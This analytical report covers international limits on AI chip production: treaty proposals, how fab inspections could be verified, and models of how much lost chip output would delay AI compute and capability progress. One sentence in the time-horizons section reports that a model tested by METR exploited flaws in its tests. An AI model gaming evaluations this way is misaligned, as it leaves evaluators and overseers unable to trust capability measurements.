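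The treaty's Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China, could also cap annual production of AI chips. The draft gives no figure, only the principle that production should replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. The cap is meant to prevent a breakout, in which a country stockpiles chips or builds spare production capacity, leaves the treaty and tries to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it. AI chip output has been growing so fast that limiting it to modest growth would put production far below trend.

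Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for equipment by pointing out that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can make chips for many. A country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

This rule could slow fabrication more than the cap would. The United States could veto new machines for SMIC, as it already tries to do through export controls. But China could also veto new machines for TSMC's fabs in Arizona.

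Article VIII would also slow the improvement of chips. It restricts research into better AI chip designs and fabrication methods, and the technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

### Why not stop production altogether?

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They reason that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, since forecasters expected AI compute to grow a hundredfold by 2030. If so, stopping production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. They add that the plan would work better the sooner governments adopted it, because every year of production adds to the stock of chips.

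All three also worked on the later treaty, which lets production continue. Critics who would rather close the whole supply chain argue that a country with no chips and no fabs might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. If chips stayed in use, a country that broke the treaty could get there quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this but think that strong monitoring, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, would be enough. Closing everything would also mean losing the AI services that people already use. And if members may own and make AI chips while outsiders can't buy them, countries have a reason to join. Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on production if monitoring or preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

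Their own figures show how short the warning could be. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so if larger groups of chips work equally efficiently,

days to reach the training limit ≈ 11,700 / number of H100s

A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed the computing limit in little more than a day. Superintelligence would presumably require much more computing than the limit allows, but the largest data centres have far more than 10,000 chips.

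The case for leaving chips in use also assumes that existing models cannot do much AI research on their own. This seemed true to Scher and colleagues in August 2025, but they warned that more capable models would require controls on using AI as well as on training it. By November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was saying that AI development might soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If that happens, limiting new chips will do less to slow AI, because AI systems running on existing chips could keep improving the algorithms.

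### A speed limit for chips

In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Tech Policy Press, 2024), Burns proposes limiting the computing power of chips instead of their number. He wants governments to aim for "computational sufficiency", meaning as much computing power as people need and no more. His reasons are energy use, cost and competition, not the dangers of advanced AI. Manufacturers have packed transistors so tightly that heat cannot easily escape, which leads to elaborate cooling, huge data centres and calls to rebuild the energy system around them. Burns gives no figure for the limit and no plan for enforcing it.

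A limit on chip speed would be a weak way to slow AI because companies could wire more chips together, as Huawei already does. Using more chips costs more and takes more power, so the limit would act like a tax on compute.

A limit might also work against Burns's aim of saving energy. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009, and every 2.3 years between 2008 and 2023. Burns thinks this was a by-product of packing more transistors onto chips, and that a deliberate effort to save energy would have led to different designs. That may be true, but if demand for AI stayed the same, a limit that stopped transistor density from rising could increase total energy use until those designs arrived.

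| Proposal | New AI chips | Existing AI chips | What inspectors would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored production (Scher and colleagues) | Allowed at plants that accept monitoring | Stay in use under monitoring | Where every new chip goes |
| Annual cap (optional in the same treaty) | Enough for replacement and modest growth | Stay in use under monitoring | How many chips each plant makes |
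| Moratorium (Barnett and colleagues) | None | Unaffected unless governments add other controls | Whether production has stopped |
| Speed limit (Burns) | Allowed up to a set speed | Unaffected | How fast each new design is |

### Checking that a fab has closed

Barnett and colleagues rate the verified shutdown of a fab as highly feasible, meaning that it faces no technical hurdles. Satellite images and electricity use would show whether the fab was running, and a rival government could collect much of this evidence without entering the building.

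A moratorium on AI chips is easiest to verify from outside if the whole fab closes. The lines that make AI processors can also make phone and laptop chips, and satellites cannot show which kind a fab is making. Governments could therefore close leading-edge fabs entirely, which would be easy to verify but would deprive phone makers of chips, or they could allow phone chip production and send inspectors into the fabs.

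Electricity use could also be misleading if the owner wanted to keep an idle fab ready to reopen. The clean rooms would still need much of their usual power, so the fab might look like a working one. Switching them off would be more convincing evidence that production had stopped, but it would make the fab harder to restart.

### Checking that a fab keeps to a cap

Inspectors could not verify a cap on chip production from outside a fab, because its electricity use is a poor indicator of how many chips it makes. Barnett and colleagues rate fab inspections as only moderately feasible, meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice.

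*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspections could help verify an agreement to limit AI chip production. Chipmakers would register their fabs with a central authority and record each transfer of components along the supply chain. Inspectors would visit the fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories. They would check that each fab had the capacity its owner declared and was not making or shipping chips without permission.

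The number of fabs is manageable. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that make cutting-edge AI chips, and the treaty's commentary says that only two or three plants probably run the 5-nanometre process used to make most of these chips. Barnett and colleagues count dozens, apparently because they define advanced fabs more broadly.

Counting the chips is harder than counting the fabs, because many dies on each wafer don't work:

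working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a wafer holds 60 AI dies, of which 42 work, and the fab reports only 36. The fab could hide six dies per wafer, or 60,000 a month if it processed 10,000 wafers a month. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the scrap as well as the finished products. Under a similar rule in the treaty, a defective AI chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. A second count at the packaging plant would also help, since a hidden die is of little use for AI until someone joins it to memory.

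Inspectors would also need a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the one in American export controls, which is based on total performance, performance per unit of chip area and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. The treaty's commentary suggests looking for large amounts of HBM and for circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in neural networks. But a definition that relied on HBM would miss the half of Huawei's 2026 AI chips that use slower memory, and a cap on HBM alone would encourage other companies to use slower memory too.

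Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile plants for up to 13 years, weighing and sometimes x-raying any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Wafers are far easier to hide than missiles, so monitoring a fab's gates would achieve much less. Inspectors would have to go inside, where they might learn trade secrets. TSMC would not want Chinese inspectors to see its most advanced processes, and SMIC would not want Americans to see how it works around export controls.

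### Could a country build a secret fab?

Governments probably could not agree to limit AI chip production yet, but Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to detecting the construction of new advanced fabs. Inspectors could also track lithography machines, which come from very few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or fabrication, and governments could check that these people were not working on secret projects.

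Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, agree that a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips today and expect this to hold for some years. Fab controls would weaken as dangerous AI came to need less compute, because a smaller and simpler fab could then make enough chips. But a secret fab would still be easier to find than a secret data centre with the same capability. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect secret stocks of existing chips to defeat an agreement before secret fabs do.

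### How would the two countries share a cap?

China's separate supply chain makes a joint limit harder to negotiate. Scher and colleagues mention this supply chain as a caveat to their claim that governments could monitor production, but deciding how much each side can make may be harder than monitoring it. If Nvidia and Huawei both halved their output, Nvidia would still make 26 times as much computing power as Huawei, and China would be agreeing to stay behind. If each could make one million H100-equivalents a year, Nvidia would have to cut its output by 96%, while Huawei could slightly increase its own.

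Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for declaring weapons. It is also a precedent for unequal limits. Japan accepted a three-to-five ratio in its largest warships relative to Britain and to the United States, but came to resent it and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

A complete halt avoids the need to agree on each country's share of production, but it still favours the country with more chips, the United States. China might accept this if it feared superintelligence more than American superiority, or if the treaty gave it access to chips in other countries. It would have less reason to accept if it expected to catch up soon.

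Taiwan's status is a further complication. Many of the inspections would take place there, but China does not recognise Taiwan as a state and would object to its signing a treaty as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced a similar problem, and it inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a member.

### Who would be tempted to cheat?

A country that secretly broke the limit would keep most of the benefits of better AI, while everyone would share the danger. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be willing to spend billions of dollars to evade inspections, and want to make violations many times slower or more expensive, for example by forcing a prohibited training run to take over 100 times as long.

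Inspections would not stop a government from openly leaving the agreement. A capped fab would still have its machines and engineers, perhaps used to make phone chips, and could return to AI chips when its government withdrew. Fabricating and packaging the first additional chips would take about half a year. That would give other governments more warning than existing data centres would, but much less than if the fab had been dismantled.

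China could order SMIC to resume production, but the United States would need Taiwan's cooperation to get chips from most of TSMC's fabs. American officials might therefore see a production treaty as riskier than they would based on the current gap in output alone.

How much time a pause gains also depends on which countries join it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without making anyone else stop, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

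### Would buyers of ordinary chips pay for it?

A cap on AI chips could make phones and laptops cheaper at first. Orders for AI processors have filled TSMC's advanced lines, so limiting those orders would free capacity for other customers. Memory makers could also switch some production from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ordinary memory, which is in short supply.

Scher and colleagues expect little effect on other chips because inspectors can easily tell them apart from AI chips. That is plausible for monitoring and for a cap applied at advanced packaging, a step used almost only for AI chips. But they leave out two longer-term effects. Sales of AI chips help pay for the next generation of fabs, which also make phone processors, so a cap could leave less money for those fabs. Both kinds of chip are also made with the same processes, so Article VIII's limits on fabrication research could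 hold back phones and laptops unless regulators found a way to separate the two.

### The chips that already exist

A production limit alone would leave existing chips in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but from public sources it has matched only about 15% of the 20.2 million to particular data centres. Intelligence agencies and police could locate many more.

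Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to locate and declare every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit. They argue that this search would be necessary even if new chips soon outnumbered old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. A cap on production strengthens their case, since old chips would remain a large part of the total for longer.

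Barnett and colleagues' moratorium avoids the search but lets owners keep all their existing chips. The stock would shrink only as chips wore out, and better algorithms would let developers do more with the remaining chips. A sudden end to the moratorium could then create the hardware overhang that Bostrom worried about.

### What have governments endorsed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit chips. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi first discussed AI guardrails that year in Beijing in May and signed nothing.

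Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September, agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's account emphasised jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi called for safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted restrictions.

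Trump and Xi still disagreed in Shenzhen in November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi said AI should stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), but that rule would not limit how many chips an army could use.

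Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement on broader principles, in a "Manchester Compact" with four aims. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors. None of these aims, as announced by the Prime Minister's Office, mentions chips or fabs. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the compact would need American and Chinese support.

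Governments limit only their rivals' chips. New American restrictions on AI chips were already threatening the improvement in relations with China when the Shenzhen summit ended, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Both countries are also paying for more fabs at home.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest working toward the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The new channel for AI incidents could be one such measure. A shared register of AI chip sales would be a plausible next step. It would give inspectors a starting point, though it would not reduce production.

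## How much would lost chip output reduce the world's AI computing power?

If the world lost 60% of its AI chip output for a year, the total computing power of all AI chips in service would end the year about six months behind its trend. Losing 90% would put it about ten months behind. After that year, the delay could last indefinitely or shrink to a few weeks, depending on how production recovered.

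### How large is the stock?

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was three times as much as a year earlier. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) puts the growth in this total at 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. At about that pace, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

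A second estimate is similar. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at about two-thirds. At that share, all designers together would add about 35 million, bringing the stock to 55 million. The calculations below use 50 million.

New chips drive this growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

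Nobody has counted these chips directly. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the company's revenue from AI computing by an estimated average price per chip, which gives 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation and 2.5 million of the next, Blackwell, through October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive gave figures of 4 million and 3 million, so the estimates were about 8% too high for the H100's generation and 15% too low for Blackwell. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from what Google pays Broadcom. It is least sure about Amazon's chips, for which the evidence is mostly indirect.

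Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit, because it compares chips only by their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic operations.

An error in the estimated size of the stock hardly affects the delay, which depends on how fast the stock grows and how much of that growth the world loses. If the true stock were 33 million or 75 million, and Epoch AI had misjudged new sales by the same proportion, the delay would be the same.

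### From wafer to working data centre

A sold chip may not be running yet. Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers to a server maker, which still has to build the server and ship it to the final customer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says installation then takes weeks or months. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

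If the typical chip waits one quarter between sale and first use, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it waits two quarters. Buyers had the other 4 to 8 million in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished data centres.

A wafer that enters the fab today will probably add to the AI computing power in use in seven to twelve months, including the half-year from blank silicon to sale. If the fabs stopped but packaging continued, computing power in use would stay on trend for three to eight months. This lag would delay the loss but not reduce it, because data centres would have to wait just as long for new chips after the fabs restarted.

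### A model of the delay

Suppose the stock S grows at a steady continuous rate g. For 2.5-fold annual growth, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.916. Over T years the fabs would normally add S × (e^(gT) − 1). If the world loses a fraction f of that output,

stock after T years = S × [1 + (1 − f)(e^(gT) − 1)]

On its old trend, the stock would have reached this size sooner. The delay is the difference between the two dates:

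delay = T − ln[1 + (1 − f)(e^(gT) − 1)] / g

If the world has a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents that would grow to 125 million in a normal year, fabs would normally add 75 million. Losing 60% of that output would cut the addition to 30 million, and the stock would end the year at 80 million. At the normal growth rate, it would have reached 80 million after 0.51 years, so the delay is 0.49 years. With a 90% loss, the stock would end the year at 57.5 million, which it would normally have reached after eight weeks, so the delay is 0.85 years.

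The model fits recent data fairly well. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches 20 million should have gained 4.1 million in the preceding quarter. Epoch AI's estimates imply a gain of about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025.

| Share of output lost | Delay after one year | Delay after two years | Delay if the loss never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 years | 0.10 years | Levels off at 0.11 years |
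| 30% | 0.22 years | 0.32 years | Levels off at 0.39 years |
| 60% | 0.49 years | 0.77 years | Levels off at 1.0 years |
| 90% | 0.85 years | 1.54 years | Levels off at 2.5 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 2 years | Grows without limit |

A stoppage of all Taiwan's fabs would be close to the 90% row.

The last column is less intuitive. Output that is 60% below trend matches the trend level of a year earlier, so a permanent 60% loss would keep the world one year behind, but the delay would never grow. Permanently halving output would cause a delay of only about nine months. A government that wanted a long delay would have to stop output from growing. If the fabs kept making AI compute at today's rate, then by the end of the first year the delay would be only three and a half months, but by the end of the third it would be more than a year and a half, and it would keep growing.

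### What happens when production restarts?

Suppose all AI chip production stops for exactly one year. If it restarts at its old level and then grows at its old rate, everything happens one year late, and the delay never shrinks.

If output instead jumps straight back to its old trend, the delay shrinks quickly. Two years after the stop began it is about three and a half months. After three years, the trend stock would have been 15.6 times its original size, and the actual stock is 14.1 times:

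delay = ln(15.625 / 14.125) / 0.916 ≈ 0.11 years

That is just under six weeks. The fabs never make the missing 75 million H100-equivalents, but by then they equal less than 10% of the trend stock.

The actual delay would probably fall between these cases, because engineers could keep designing better chips while the fabs were idle. Nvidia and its rivals might then restart with as many chips as before, each a year better. Computing power per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI, so output would restart at 1.6 times its old level, compared with the 2.5 times it would have reached without the stop. If growth then returned to normal, three years after the stop began the delay would be about six and a half months.

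The growth rate is uncertain, especially after 2026. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion this year, nearly 1% of world output, but sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly.

| Annual growth of the stock | Delay from losing 60% for a year | Delay from losing 90% for a year | Delay three years after a one-year stop began, if output returned to trend |
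|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.55 years | 0.88 years | 21 weeks |
| 2-fold | 0.51 years | 0.86 years | 10 weeks |
| 2.5-fold | 0.49 years | 0.85 years | 6 weeks |
| 3-fold | 0.46 years | 0.83 years | 4 weeks |

The industry's growth rate has little effect on the initial delay but strongly affects how long recovery takes. When growth is slow, new chips take longer to make the loss negligible.

### Unsold chips and old chips

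Chip companies could partly offset a stoppage by selling their inventories, which Epoch AI does not count in the stock. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished products in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to produce, so that inventory could have contained up to 1.4 million B200s. A B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so they would amount to about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or eight weeks of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. The actual reserve was smaller, because the inventory also included networking equipment and probably the older H200s meant for China. If every company had eight weeks of its 2026 output in reserve when a one-year stoppage began, the delay at the end would be about eleven months instead of twelve.

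Meanwhile, the existing chips would keep ageing. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but it does not subtract retired chips from its totals because there are so few old ones. In its sales tables, the Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or about 3% of a stock of 50 million.

Retirements would matter more during a stoppage, when no new chips replaced the old ones. If production stopped throughout 2027 and chips lasted only three years, owners would also lose the chips they bought in 2024, about a tenth of the stock, and the delay would grow from a year to a year and six weeks. If chips lasted six years, retirements would add a few days. Operators publish little about how often chips fail sooner than that. Each 1% of the stock that failed in a year would add about four days to the delay from a one-year stop.

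Owners would also have good reason to keep their chips in use longer. Companies often replace a working chip because a newer one does more per dollar and per watt, and that reason disappears when they can't buy newer ones. Older chips can still do demanding work. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model that developers trained on it.

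### What else does the model leave out?

The model measures losses in AI chips rather than wafers. If only wafers were scarce, higher prices would lead chipmakers to shift wafers from phone chips to AI chips, but a shortage of packaging or high-bandwidth memory could not be offset in this way.

AI companies could also move existing chips to more valuable work. Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. It could give some of that capacity to its AI laboratory, but would lose advertising revenue. Some developers could use gaming chips, which Epoch AI does not count. These changes would add little to the compute stock, but they would reduce the effect of a shortage on AI development.

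A government might also stop chips from improving without reducing the number that fabs make. If the total computing power of the chips made each year normally grows 2.5-fold and each chip improves 1.6-fold, the number of chips made grows by about 56% a year. If that number kept growing but the chips stopped improving, the stock of computing power would be about two months behind trend after one year and eleven months behind after three. A freeze on improvement therefore causes a much shorter delay than a stoppage at first, but after three years the delay is nearly as long as that from a one-year stop after which output restarted at its old level.

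This estimate could be too high or too low. Some past improvement came from using less precise numbers, down from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little room left to shrink them. Chips may therefore improve more slowly even without a freeze, in which case a freeze would reduce computing power by less. But peak arithmetic speed doesn't capture all the improvements in newer chips. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year in which peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. A freeze could therefore hold back the use of agents much more than the stock figures suggest.

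### Who would lose most?

American data centres would lose the most chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If buyers shared a 60% loss in those proportions, the United States would receive about 32 million fewer H100-equivalents in a year and China 4.5 million fewer.

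Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the top American hyperscalers. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may have added between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then.

The split would be different if the loss came from Taiwan, because Huawei could keep making chips at SMIC. That would narrow the gap only slightly. If Chinese companies still own 5% of the stock, and Huawei repeats its 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents as the world's only remaining producer, the Chinese share would rise to about 7% in a year. If only Huawei stopped production, the world's stock would fall behind by about six days, with nearly all of the loss in China.

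China may still suffer more from a general chip shortage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises Epoch AI research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. The finding covers chips of all kinds, and an economy can be short of ordinary chips without losing much AI compute.

The companies planning the fastest growth would fall furthest short of their plans. After a total one-year stop, a company that had planned to quadruple its compute would have a quarter of what it expected, while one that had planned to grow by half would have two-thirds. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had less, probably a little over a million, but its spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch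 AI.

Both companies also rent most of their compute. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and rents some to Anthropic, a competitor. In a long shortage, Google could keep more of its chips for its own AI laboratory as rental contracts expired. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, so it would have a commercial reason to sell them new chips before supplying smaller cloud companies and newcomers.

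OpenAI and Anthropic could try to outbid other renters. Epoch AI estimates that together they used only 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. But to keep quadrupling their compute every year, they would have to go from a 20% share to 80% during a one-year stop in chip production. Their share has probably risen since then, which would make that pace impossible to sustain for a full year.

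Much of the loss would then fall on customers with less money, such as smaller developers, universities and companies that run open-weight models. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% that year, even though production was still growing. If compute becomes much scarcer, Epoch AI expects the most capable models to become more expensive to use and everyday users to switch to smaller, cheaper ones.

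## How far would less computing power delay AI progress?

A year without new AI chips would initially delay AI progress by only about eight months, because researchers could keep improving algorithms on the chips they already had. If chip output then resumed at its old level, the delay would eventually grow to almost a year. These estimates come from extending a published model of AI progress to a case it does not cover. They would be too high if AI systems became able to speed up AI research without more chips.

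### From compute to the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve relating each AI's success rate to those times. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

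The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon, Y, depend on training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck.

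If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times that rate. Chips therefore affect AI twice, by training larger models and by finding better algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow together,

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. On those figures, a company that quadruples its compute every year should see its models' time horizon double about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If its compute only doubled every year, half the growth rate, each doubling of the time horizon would take about 14 months.

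Adding human researchers to the model changes this result only slightly. In a version where OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### How good is the evidence for the model?

The model predicts that, with algorithms held fixed, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they allowed for some models having too little training data for their size.

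The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and the gains seem to level off for the largest models. It also tests only the first equation, so it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress slows when experimental compute grows more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would complete them with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests.

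The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the journey falls in the slow period:

delay = doublings still needed when growth slows × extra time per doubling

If each doubling takes seven months longer, a milestone two doublings away comes 14 months late, and one ten doublings away comes almost six years late. Diminishing returns would lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the gains from compute shrink at larger scales, their projected delay for AI completing one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

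### Time horizons in 2026

Measured time horizons have grown faster than the model would predict from compute alone. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend using more long tasks and found that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. At the faster pace, the time horizon grows nearly sevenfold a year. With the parameters above, this growth would require compute to increase almost ninefold a year, about twice as fast as OpenAI's compute has recently grown.

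Algorithms probably account for much of the difference. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind these models, takes up a large share of compute spending. Until then, companies can expand reinforcement learning by moving compute from other uses. They could do this even during a chip shortage, but only once.

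The latest measurements are too imprecise to settle the matter. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Claude models released ten weeks apart, but the 95% confidence interval for the second model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the tests.

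The growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though individual time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. But equal multiples may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth may therefore have required unusually little compute.

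AI also does worse on tasks that computers cannot mark automatically. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks was to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

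Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. For September, the extrapolation gives a task length of about 27 hours at 80% reliability. Naam's central estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. The extrapolation is 133 times the OpenAI estimate, or about seven doublings, and 177 times the Google estimate. If reliable real-world work is that much further away than the benchmarks suggest, a chip shortage has more time to delay it.

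### What would a temporary halt do?

Whitfill and colleagues consider slower growth, not a halt, and their shortcut of setting algorithmic progress at λ/β times compute growth fails if compute stops growing. It would imply that algorithms stop improving at once. The second equation gives a more plausible answer, because researchers can still run experiments on the chips they have. With constant experimental compute,

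A after t years = A₀ × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the quality of the algorithms when the halt begins and g is their continuous growth rate until then. Take a company that normally quadruples its compute every year. Its algorithms would normally improve 3.7-fold a year, which makes g about 1.32. If β is 1, they would improve 2.3-fold during a year without new chips. Ideas become harder to find, and the company no longer gets more compute to look for them.

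| Share of new chips lost for a year | Growth in the company's compute | Growth in time horizon | AI delay at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 3.4-fold | – |
| 60% | 2.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 4 months |
| 90% | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 7 months |
| 100% | None | 1.5-fold | 8 months |

Nobody has measured β well, but the last figure stays between 7.5 and 9 months for any β from 0.5 to 2.

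If the company's compute resumed its old growth from where it had stopped, the AI delay would keep growing after the fabs restarted, reaching almost eleven months a year later and eventually a full year. The experiments from the idle year would give the company a small head start, but it would soon have so many more chips that it could repeat them all in a few months. If chip output instead jumped back to its old trend, most of the delay in both compute and AI would disappear.

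A long halt in compute growth would delay progress much more. After five years of constant compute, the time horizon would have grown only 2.5-fold, which normally takes nine months.

These estimates assume the company can't get chips from anyone else. A rich company could rent some from competitors, which would shift part of its delay to them. The model also leaves out the months it takes to train and release an AI system, so users would notice a halt later than researchers would.

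### Can software make up for missing chips?

The table overstates the delay if algorithms improve quickly even on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

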